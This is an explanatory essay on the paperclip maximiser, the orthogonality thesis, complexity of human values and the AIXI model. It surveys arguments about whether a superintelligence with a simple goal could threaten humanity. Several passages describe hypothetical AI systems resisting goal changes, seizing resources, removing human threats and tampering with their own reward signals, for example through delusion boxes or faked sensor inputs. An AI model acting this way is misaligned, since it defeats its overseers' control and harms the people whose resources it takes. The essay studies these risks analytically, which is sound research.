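# Simple goals and general intelligence in arguments for AI risk

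## What is the puzzle, and what do its terms mean?

The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Writers on AI risk use it to argue that a machine could wipe out humanity without hatred, ambition or any other human motive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) first published the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goals of a machine far more capable than any person. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to give it another goal. In the process, it uses up what people need to live.

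Hardly anyone offers this as a forecast, and the philosopher Steve Petersen (2020) remarks in *Machines learning values* that no one thinks such a machine likely. Paperclips were chosen because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that has discussed AI risk for many years. The example also works with other goals. A machine whose goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might convert all available matter into computer processors, and one whose goal was to get rid of cancer could do so by vaporising everyone who might develop it.

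Readers disagree about the moral of the story. Many take it to be about careless instructions, since the machine makes paperclips because someone asked for them. LessWrong credits the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mentioned it on a mailing list, and reports that he has since described a different lesson. In his version, the designers aim at some other goal, but the machine's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans, such as making tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. The goal is equally simple in both versions, but in his version nobody chose it. That difference matters a good deal if people train their machines instead of programming them line by line.

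Either way, the example raises the question of why the machine must be generally intelligent if such a simple goal is enough for catastrophe. An ordinary paperclip factory already turns steel into paperclips without threatening anyone. The usual answer is that a machine needs very broad abilities to overcome human resistance. But then it is hard to see why a mind that could master physics, politics and presumably moral philosophy would keep pursuing only paperclips. LessWrong concedes that the behaviour "may seem more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence".

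### Goals, models and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. Petersen illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. It learned to value its queen above its knights, yet it will sacrifice the queen whenever that wins the game. Winning is its final goal and keeping the queen is instrumental. For people, money is the usual example of an instrumental goal. Someone wants money for a holiday, wants the holiday in order to relax, and wants to relax in order to feel good, but has little to say when asked why they want to feel good. Here, a simple goal means a final goal with a short description, such as maximising the number of paperclips.

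Petersen sets aside the question of whether a machine really has goals. If a system processes its inputs so that its behaviour reliably increases the number of paperclips, then it values paperclips in the only sense that matters for human safety, whether or not it has an inner life.

Researchers often represent final goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent favours. For the paperclip maximiser the number is just the count of paperclips. Outcomes are usually uncertain, so a further rule is necessary for choosing between actions. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the one that AI research took over from decision theory: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total.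 In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is its utility. Suppose one plan will certainly produce 1,000 paperclips, while another has a 1% chance of producing a million and otherwise produces none. The expected utilities are 1,000 and 10,000, so the maximiser takes the gamble. The formula places no limit on what U may measure. It works equally well for paperclips, chess victories or human happiness, provided that someone can put a number on them.

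The probabilities have to come from somewhere, and their source is the agent's world model: its internal representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict what its actions will do. A paperclip maximiser's world model might include the fact that factories need steel, and also the fact that frightened people cut off power supplies. Petersen describes a design that keeps the two components apart, with a state estimator to work out what the world is like and a utility function to score it. His example shows why the separation matters. A machine that gets its reward for seeing paperclips could tape a photograph of a huge pile of them in front of its own camera. A machine that scores the state of the world has no such reason to cheat, because a photograph adds nothing to the number of real paperclips. (Petersen suspects that the two components would not stay so neatly apart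 in a system that learns.)

"Intelligence" is the most troublesome word in the subject. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is instrumental intelligence, and a navigation program has a little of it, since it finds good routes to any address but does not assess whether the trip is worth making. General intelligence is cognitive ability across nearly all domains. An ordinary adult shows it by learning to cook, settling a quarrel and filling in a tax form. Müller and Cannon hold that general intelligence also includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, and they argue that the case for AI risk shifts between the instrumental and general senses.

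A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom listed scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those domains, and gave two examples that do not qualify. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was good only at chess. The scientific community does things that no single person can, but it is not unified enough to count as one intellect; for example, nobody can hold a conversation with it. A machine that outdid the best physicists, novelists and diplomats at their own work would qualify.

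Müller and Cannon use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction. They distinguish it from the wider class of catastrophic risks, which includes any very large and lasting damage. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, while a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential.

### The standard argument

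Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual case for existential risk from AI as an argument with two premises:

- Premise 1 (the singularity claim): people may well come to build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2 (the orthogonality thesis): how intelligent a machine is places no limit on which goals it can have.
- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from superintelligent AI.

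The singularity claim goes back to a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which Müller and Cannon quote. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Under the singularity premise, no one can count on that condition being met, because it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself.

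Losing control of a superintelligent machine would not necessarily be a disaster. Some people who expect superintelligence, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, look forward to it, and they would have good reason to if every superintelligent machine were bound to be ethical. The orthogonality thesis comes in several strengths, but the basic idea is that intelligence does not guarantee any particular goals, so a superintelligent machine need not be ethical. Together, the two premises imply that humanity faces a machine that it cannot control and whose goals could be almost anything, including goals that no human could survive. The argument concludes only that there is a risk of this, but Müller and Cannon accept that something so destructive deserves discussion even if one thinks it very improbable.

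Bostrom's 2012 paper explains how a machine with an odd but seemingly harmless goal, such as calculating the decimals of pi, could do harm. Such a machine would often have instrumental reasons to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats to itself, and human beings could be both a threat and a resource. The argument therefore also covers goals that have nothing to do with people.

### Two claims about complex values

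Discussions of AI risk often involve two claims about the complexity of values. The first is that a machine can be dangerous even if its own values are simple. The second is that human values are complex, which makes them hard to write down for a machine to follow. The claims are easy to confuse because both come up when people discuss the example of an AI that maximizes paperclips.

Bostrom writes that an AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and that such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values. In the argument for AI risk, this means that a machine's lack of greed, pride or malice is no evidence that it is safe.

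The fullest short statement of the claim about people is Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people would want. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A million repetitions of the letter A have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, while a million random letters need a program about as long as the letters themselves. *Complexity of value* proposes that human values are closer to the random letters than to the repeated A. Its first piece of evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, which includes health, truth, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and the just distribution of goods. These do not seem to reduce to one another. Giving a person a little more freedom may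 make them happier, but an agent that cared only about happiness, and had the power to pursue it without limit, would fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness and leave out freedom.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reach a similar view by asking what would happen if an all-powerful genie enforced a moral theory to the letter. A genie told to maximise pleasure might cover the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running one pleasant experience in a loop. One told to minimise suffering would painlessly kill everyone. Yudkowsky adds in *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences) that leaving out a single value can be ruinous. In his example, a mind with every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might replay its best experience until the end of time.

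The thought experiments make any particular short formula hard to believe in, but they cannot rule out one that nobody has thought of. Arbital acknowledges this and relies instead on a counting argument: fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990 bytes. This is true of strings in general, but human values are not a random sample of strings, so the argument is weaker evidence than the examples. The claim also covers only goals that somebody writes out directly. It leaves open whether a machine could learn human values by studying people, which Petersen considers the best hope of avoiding disaster.

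If human values are complex, even careful and well-meaning designers would probably fail to write down a goal that was safe to pursue without limit. The claim that human values are complex does not follow from the claim that values can vary freely with intelligence, or vice versa. Arbital points out that if what is right had a short description, a kind machine could be easy to build even though paperclip maximisers were possible. Human values could also be very complex without making AI less safe, if every sufficiently intelligent machine came to share them. An older LessWrong entry, also titled *Complexity of value*, combines the two claims to argue that a random AI is very unlikely to promote human values. The inference is reasonable if both claims are true, but a critic can dispute either one and accept the other.

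### Three claims that are hard to hold together

With the terms in place, the puzzle comes down to three claims, each of which has something going for it.

- Danger needs no rich values. A machine with one plain goal could bring about a catastrophe.
- Danger needs general ability. Only a machine that is competent across nearly all domains could escape human control.
- General ability brings reflection and richer values. A mind that can think about anything can think about its own goals, and it would not keep one as plain as making paperclips.

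The paperclip maximiser illustrates the claim about rich values. The singularity claim depends on the need for general ability, because it concerns an intellect that outdoes people at nearly everything, including designing machines. Müller and Cannon base their point about reflection on the human case. A person raised to care only about counting sand could think it over and change their mind, so one would expect a far greater intellect to be able to do the same.

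If every dangerous machine has general ability, and every machine with general ability ends up with richer values, then every dangerous machine ends up with richer values. A paperclip maximiser could not be both dangerous and single-minded. This follows only if both claims hold without exception. If general ability only tends to enrich a machine's values, a dangerous paperclip maximiser is possible but unusual, and the dispute is about how unusual.

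Most people who worry about AI risk reject the claim about reflection, or at least the part about richer values. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethical questions have right answers that can be found by reasoning. He still expects a machine with one clearly defined top goal to keep it, because changing that goal would make achieving it less likely. He adds that this reasoning may not apply to people, who often have no identifiable top goal. One can also loosen the requirement of general ability. LessWrong, for example, describes a heavily automated society in which an AI on the borderline of general intelligence takes over using a fairly narrow trick.

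The remaining option is to give up the claim that a machine can be dangerous without rich values, but that alone would not make anyone safer. A machine could reflect at length and come to care about many things but not human survival. Reflection would protect people only if it led to better values as well as more of them, which is a considerably stronger claim.

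## What does the orthogonality thesis say about simple and complex goals?

The orthogonality thesis is the main reason people give for thinking that a highly intelligent machine could keep a goal as simple as making paperclips. Its usual wording is from Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures a graph with intelligence and final goals on axes at right angles, or "orthogonal", to each other, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. For example, two agents could both have the goal of counting grains of sand, even if one did it badly and the other with superhuman ingenuity.

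Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only instrumental intelligence, which doesn't include good judgement about what to want. The orthogonality thesis would be much harder to believe if it did. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how much this definition leaves out. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning. He treats moral facts in the same way. Even if they exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly without whatever faculty it takes to understand them.

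The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If Hume was right, learning alone could never give a machine a new final goal. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. The thesis would also hold if, for example, an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs.

### An asymmetry between simple and complex goals

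Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because they would take up too much memory. An agent's goals also have to be connected to its decisions to count as its goals, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

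Limits on memory and processing may prevent a less capable mind from having a complex goal, but nothing in the thesis implies that a capable mind needs one. A thermostat, for example, could not store the full range of human values. The goal of making more paperclips is simple enough for almost any system that can count, and a highly intelligent system could have it too. On a graph of intelligence against goal complexity, the region of low intelligence and complex goals is therefore empty, but the region of high intelligence and simple goals, where the paperclip maximiser belongs, is not ruled out.

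Bostrom describes a pressure towards simpler goals. If part of an agent's utility function takes a lot of resources to store and is very unlikely to affect any decision, the agent has an instrumental reason to delete it. Other pressures could add goals. For instance, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to build in than human-like ones is a separate claim about engineering, while the thesis concerns what could exist. In a footnote, he warns that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans. His claim about simple goals is most plausible when programmers write out the goal, and less obviously true of machines that acquire goals through training.

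### The weak form and the strong form

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. In the weak version, an agent that pursues paperclips could exist, but it might be a bizarre machine that barely works. In the strong version, the agent could be as good as any rival. It need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect, because an agent is as tractable as its goal. A goal is tractable if a feasible amount of computation can work out how to achieve it. Making the number of apples on a table both odd and even is impossible, so the strong version does not imply that a capable agent could achieve it.

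In Arbital's main illustration, aliens credibly promise you a million dollars for every paperclip you make. You would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips each plan would produce or looking for a better plan. You would also remember to eat, and you might study metallurgy without caring about it. According to the strong form of the thesis, an agent that did all this without pay, because it wanted paperclips, could do at least as well as a superintelligent version of you working for the money.

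The example is convincing about the planning but less so about the agent doing it, because the person who takes the job still has a human mind, with curiosity, pride and a use for the money. The conclusion that an agent with no other final goal would do as well assumes that the person's other values were not helping. Arbital recognises that this could be wrong, and that the strong form of the thesis would be false if a paperclip maximiser had to be slightly dim to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, or if it had special trouble making sure it kept wanting them.

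Arbital offers several further arguments, the crudest of which is about the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, and a claim that no mind has some property must be true of all of them. This argument usefully counters the idea that "AI" is a single new species with its own typical desires. But a commenter on the article pointed out that it proves little. A large number of possibilities doesn't guarantee that any of them has a given property. For example, there are infinitely many integers, but none has two different prime factorisations.

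A more specific argument is that a machine interested only in paperclips would study physics even without curiosity, as long as it could see that physics would help it make more paperclips later. The next argument is that its goal would be stable. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, and a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kinder for the same sort of reason. The commenter replied that this shows only that agents will try to preserve their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

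Arbital also draws on Hume's distinction between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" is a purely factual question. A machine that answered only such questions would not be mistaken about morality, because it would never consider morality.

Researchers have written down mathematical designs for agents that accept any utility function, whether it values paperclips or happiness. These designs need far too much computing power to be practical. As of early 2017, the running time of the latest designs that could reflect on themselves grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. Even so, anyone who thinks that reflection always leads to kindness must explain why researchers could make such designs practical for kind goals but never for paperclips.

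A sceptic may think this reasoning proves too much. Among so many possible minds, some presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5, yet nobody expects such a mind to excel at engineering. Arbital concedes that the comparison counts against the argument from numbers, but denies that it counts against the others. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would make an engineer get her sums wrong, but wanting only paperclips need not. Someone who thinks the sky is green also has a reason to look up and check, whereas a paperclip maximiser has no similar reason to try wanting something else.

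This reply assumes that a mind cannot be wrong about its goals in the way it can be wrong about arithmetic. *Against Coercion* (2026) considers the opposing view, that moral truths are real in the same way as mathematical truths, and concludes that humans and AI would then have a decent chance of agreeing about them.

### What someone who denies the thesis has to assert

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong tries to shift the burden of proof onto those who reject the orthogonality thesis. He first admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay clever, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe cannot function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to be feasible, and argues that highly intelligent agents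 can exist with more or less any other goal. The goal of making paperclips clearly falls into neither excluded group.

To show that such agents could exist in the real world, Armstrong imagines a designer with unlimited intelligence and computing power. (AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeker, is roughly what he has in mind.) The designer has some goal, G, and wants to build a machine that pursues G on hardware that could really exist. If the designer would succeed, then such a machine is possible, even though the designer is not. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that for at least one goal G:

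- no efficient real-world algorithm could have goal G;
- a being with unlimited resources would fail if it tried to design one;
- a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and vast resources;
- a rich and highly motivated human society could not pursue G itself;
- the same is true of every possible alien society;
- no pattern of reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, could produce a highly efficient agent with goal G;
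- no evolutionary pressure could produce one either.

Armstrong calls these seven claims extraordinarily strong. But he acknowledges that the later ones follow from the first, so a good argument that no efficient algorithm could have goal G would establish all seven. He also suggests that a human society might be motivated by a threat, such as a powerful being that will destroy it unless it designs the algorithm. But a society acting under threat works towards G only as a means to survival. Like the example of the aliens and their million dollars, this shows that capable minds can work for a strange goal, but it is weaker evidence that they can have one as their only final goal.

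In an earlier draft, posted on LessWrong as *General purpose intelligence* (2012), Armstrong also considers which machines people could actually build. He uses "incompleteness" for the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain goals, which would be enough to refute the thesis. Most critics have a stronger claim in mind, which he calls "convergence", that every such machine would end up with one of a small set of goals. He replies that designers who saw this coming would try to prevent it. For convergence to hold, all of them would have to fail, including people with immoral goals who used every trick they knew to stop their machine from developing a conscience.

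He also considers an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions. A less capable machine with the goal of making paperclips could ask the oracle what each plan would lead to and choose the one that would make the most. Together, the two would act like a superintelligence with that goal. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to say that oracles are impossible. The argument works if predictive skill can be separated from goals, which a critic who thinks that intelligence shapes goals may well dispute.

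One reader of *General purpose intelligence* thought the thesis was badly phrased. If a goal is a ranking of every possible state of the world, there are uncountably many goals, and no language could express more than a tiny fraction of them. The reader suggested an "Upscalability thesis" instead: if an agent with goal G is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This puts the claim about simple goals more clearly. A very modest machine can already have the goal of making paperclips, at least in the thin sense that its behaviour reliably produces them, so the only question is whether its intelligence can keep increasing without changing the goal.

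The comments also contain a milder denial, that an efficient agent could perhaps have goal G, but the slightest drift in its values would soon lead it to the "right" goals. A dangerous machine would then have to be built deliberately and could not result from a bug. Most of Armstrong's list does not apply to this view, since it allows that such agents are possible, but it still needs a reason why drift would lead to good goals.

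### Which goals would fail first?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, worries that if the thesis is false, kind machines could turn out to be impossible while paperclip maximisers remain possible. People who hope that the thesis is false usually hope for the opposite. In the comments on Arbital's article, Christiano objected to readers who had given the thesis a probability of 99%, and said that most of the plausible ways it could fail would be bad news.

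Christiano and Yudkowsky first had to agree on what the thesis claimed. Yudkowsky proposed counting it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equally advanced technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which any disadvantage would shrink towards zero as the agents became more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was too high even if it required only 50% efficiency, though he would call that version "very likely". The mathematical designs did not make him more confident, because they assume unlimited computing power and so are not evidence about efficiency.

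Christiano thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that failed. One possible reason is that a large agent contains many internal processes, and some may become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal. Preventing this takes effort. An agent that only wanted to expand its own influence could save some of that effort by letting its internal character shift.

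He also suggested that useful algorithms may work best when they optimise the agent's own sensory signals. Redirecting them towards the outside world might use a constant share of the agent's resources. This would be a problem whether the machine was meant to care about people or about real paperclips.

His last example is the most relevant to complexity. An agent's behaviour may have to reflect its goal even at the level of fairly small parts, in which case a longer goal takes up more storage and communication. The agent could save space by pointing to its goal, as in "I want whatever is written in the envelope". But if even the pointer is longer than the simplest goal, the simplest goal still has an advantage, and making paperclips would take less storage and communication than human values.

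This is bad news for people who want safe AI, because they need the thesis too. Arbital points out that it supports the conclusions that people could build a kind AI and that an AI they got wrong would not become kind by itself. If the thesis failed in the way Christiano describes, the danger would remain, and building a kind AI would put a project at a disadvantage. In a simple model where the more productive of two projects takes over the world, he estimated that a 5% disadvantage would reduce a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. He called the loss regrettable but far from catastrophic, and put more weight on how little anyone understands the question.

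*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues that even a goal as simple as making paperclips would also burden the machine that held it. The post accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible but doubts that one would survive competition. The machine would have to keep redefining "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changed, and to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have this burden. The post doesn't estimate the size of the burden, which may be tiny compared with the resources needed to run a superintelligence. It also concedes that a machine with a simple goal might win early and shut out its rivals. Even if the argument is right, it would not help humans, because the machines expected to win care about becoming more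 intelligent and may not care about people at all.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems scientist Francis Heylighen (2026) raises a different objection. He argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they absorb human values together with human knowledge. Arbital's version of the thesis is compatible with this, since it requires only that some possible agent has a given goal, not that every design can have it. But Heylighen also claims more generally that values help a mind to focus on what is relevant. Without them, he argues, it faces the frame problem, in which the possibilities multiply so fast that no physical computer could evaluate them all.

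Heylighen's objection is a serious one for a machine that tries to calculate everything, but it less clearly counts against simple goals. Someone paid by aliens to make paperclips would also face countless possibilities, and would ignore most of them because they were irrelevant to making paperclips. Heylighen would need to show that a machine could not learn similar shortcuts without also taking on human values.

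### Possible, likely or nearly certain?

Even if every argument for the thesis succeeds, there are three quite different conclusions that people might draw about the machines they actually build:

- A highly intelligent machine with a harmful goal is possible.
- There is a substantial chance that such a machine will have a harmful goal.
- Intelligence has almost no connection with goals, and few goals are compatible with human survival, so a harmful goal is nearly certain.

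The orthogonality thesis could mean that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that all of them are about equally likely. The word "orthogonal" makes the two readings easy to confuse, since statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals is ambiguous in the same way. His arguments, like Bostrom's and Arbital's, support only the first reading.

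The idea that an AI is nearly certain to have a harmful goal assumes that its goal is picked at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but people rarely write gibberish because they are trying to say something. AI developers are likewise trying to produce particular goals. They may fail, and even a slightly wrong goal might be disastrous, but the proportion of possible goals that are harmful does not indicate how often developers will fail.

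In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong expected the orthogonality thesis to narrow as people learned how AI would work, until the likely outcomes were the designers' chosen goals or some specific errors. In the meantime, he proposed a "Bayesian" version, in which superintelligent machines could, as far as anyone knows, have more or less any goal. A reader objected that a Bayesian would assign probabilities, and that giving every goal the same probability would be clearly wrong. Not knowing a machine's goals is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they will be bad.

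The standard argument must show that the probability of a superintelligence having a goal at odds with human existence is too high to ignore, and the orthogonality thesis cannot show this by itself. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a LessWrong post that presents Müller and Cannon's paper, concludes only that a superintelligence "might have" such a goal. Possibility alone is too weak to establish a risk that anyone should act on. For example, it is physically possible for all the air in a room to gather in one corner, but this is too unlikely to justify carrying an oxygen tank.

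The thesis can remove a reason for confidence that a capable AI system will be safe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses it in this modest way. Training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, so if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, people should not be extremely confident that their own system will be an exception. This false confidence is common enough to be worth correcting. Myers and Everett (2026) found in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* that people infer moral competence, and even moral motivation, from a machine's intelligence.

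Some versions of the argument make a much stronger claim. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper, quotes Bostrom's later view that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. He supports this claim about likelihood by combining the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin grants for the sake of argument that intelligent agents can have any goals, but argues that Bostrom still needs an account of what it is for an action to promote a goal.

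Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how bad a system's goals would have to be for it to threaten civilisation. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would hardly be such a threat. A threatening system would have to care far too little about humanity's disempowerment, or care so much about something else that disempowerment hardly mattered by comparison. Thorstad accepts that training can give systems goals that nobody intended, but he finds no good argument that those goals are likely to be bad enough to threaten civilisation.

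## Can a general intelligence run on a simple goal?

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has designed, in theory, a mind that is as general as possible and has a very simple goal, which strengthens the case for the orthogonality thesis. The only goal of this idealised agent, called AIXI, is a high total of rewards. Hutter and Shane Legg also proposed a measure of intelligence on which no agent can score higher than AIXI.

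### Measuring general intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) first defines intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In its model, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar when it is right. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

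Rewards are necessary because a tester can't explain the task in words to a dog or an arbitrary machine. A dog trainer, for example, gives treats instead, and the dog works out what earns them.

The formula for an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
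- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, or the length of its shortest program in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

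There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Other weights would change which agents score highest, but the score would still be a sum of rewards.

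Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and how much reward followed. That program would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

Each environment in the sum has its own rewards. One rewards correct guesses about coins, another rewards checkmate, and a third might reward making paperclips. A high score therefore requires competence at a huge number of different tasks. Yet the agent can treat every task as a means of collecting reward, and Legg and Hutter accept that this goal is "in a sense" fixed. Choosing good goals doesn't raise the score. Even a paperclip maximiser that planned well would get a low score if it ignored every other reward, because most environments don't reward making paperclips.

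### How AIXI works

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI in one line. Slightly condensed, its action in cycle k is

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Each "max" is over the actions that the agent could take in one cycle, and the Σ next to it is over the observations and rewards that could follow. The last cycle of the agent's life is m. The final sum is over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is a universal computer. In words, these are the programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly that sequence of observations and rewards. It is easiest to read the equation from right to left:

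1. AIXI treats every possible program as a hypothesis about its environment, and drops a program as soon as its output conflicts with what has happened.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more.
3. For each possible future, it adds up the rewards from now until cycle m.
4. It searches for the best plan by alternately averaging over what might happen and choosing the best action, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's replies.
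5. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, or 80% of the total. If the shorter program predicts a reward for pressing the left button, and the longer one predicts the same reward for pressing the right, AIXI presses left. If no reward comes, it drops the shorter program and presses right next time. AIXI learns only by dropping programs in this way. It needs no built-in knowledge of buttons, physics or people, because one of the possible programs describes them.

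All of AIXI's generality is in steps 1, 2 and 4, which cover prediction and search. Its goal, the sum of rewards in step 3, is very simple. Hutter expects abilities such as creativity and logical reasoning to emerge because they help to collect reward, though he says most of these claims still need proof. Some practical evidence comes from a scaled-down approximation of AIXI, which learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. These are small achievements by current standards, but the same program managed all of them with the same goal.

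AIXI is a good argument that broad competence is logically compatible with a simple goal, but a much weaker argument that a real machine could combine the two. No ordinary computer, however powerful, could run AIXI exactly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Hutter's bounded variant, AIXItl, avoids that problem but is still far too slow to use. AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on, so nothing in that world can damage it or read its code, whereas any actual computer is exposed to both.

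AIXI also differs from the paperclip maximiser in the kind of goal it can have. Armstrong argues in *General purpose intelligence* that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, so AIXI could serve any such goal. In a footnote, he sets aside the difficulties of measuring whether a goal has been achieved, but these are most of the problem for a goal like making paperclips. Arbital points out that AIXItl's goals can only be functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would not be easy to give it goals about objects in the world.

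### What a reward-seeker might do to its rewards

If AIXI ran a paperclip factory and got a reward each time a counter at the end of the production line went up, it could get more reward by making more paperclips or by taking control of the counter. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes between tampering with the mechanism that calculates the reward and tampering with the information that goes into the calculation. In an example of the second kind, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stops driving.

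In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its inputs before it receives them. They argue that a reward-seeking agent modelled on AIXI would use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. Suppose honest work would earn it an average of 0.5. If P is the probability that the box exists, using it is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × 0.5 + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that work earns the maximum reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds two thirds. For an average honest reward of r, the threshold is 1/(2 − r). The argument assumes that the agent has explored enough for its estimate of P to pass this threshold.

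Ring and Orseau also consider agents that don't seek reward. One has a specific goal and judges from its observations whether it has achieved it. It would use the box to fake the observations it was hoping for if that was quicker than achieving the goal. An agent that wanted to predict its inputs correctly would use the box to feed itself predictable ones. Only an agent that wanted to learn about its environment would avoid using the box constantly, because it would learn nothing about the world from faked observations.

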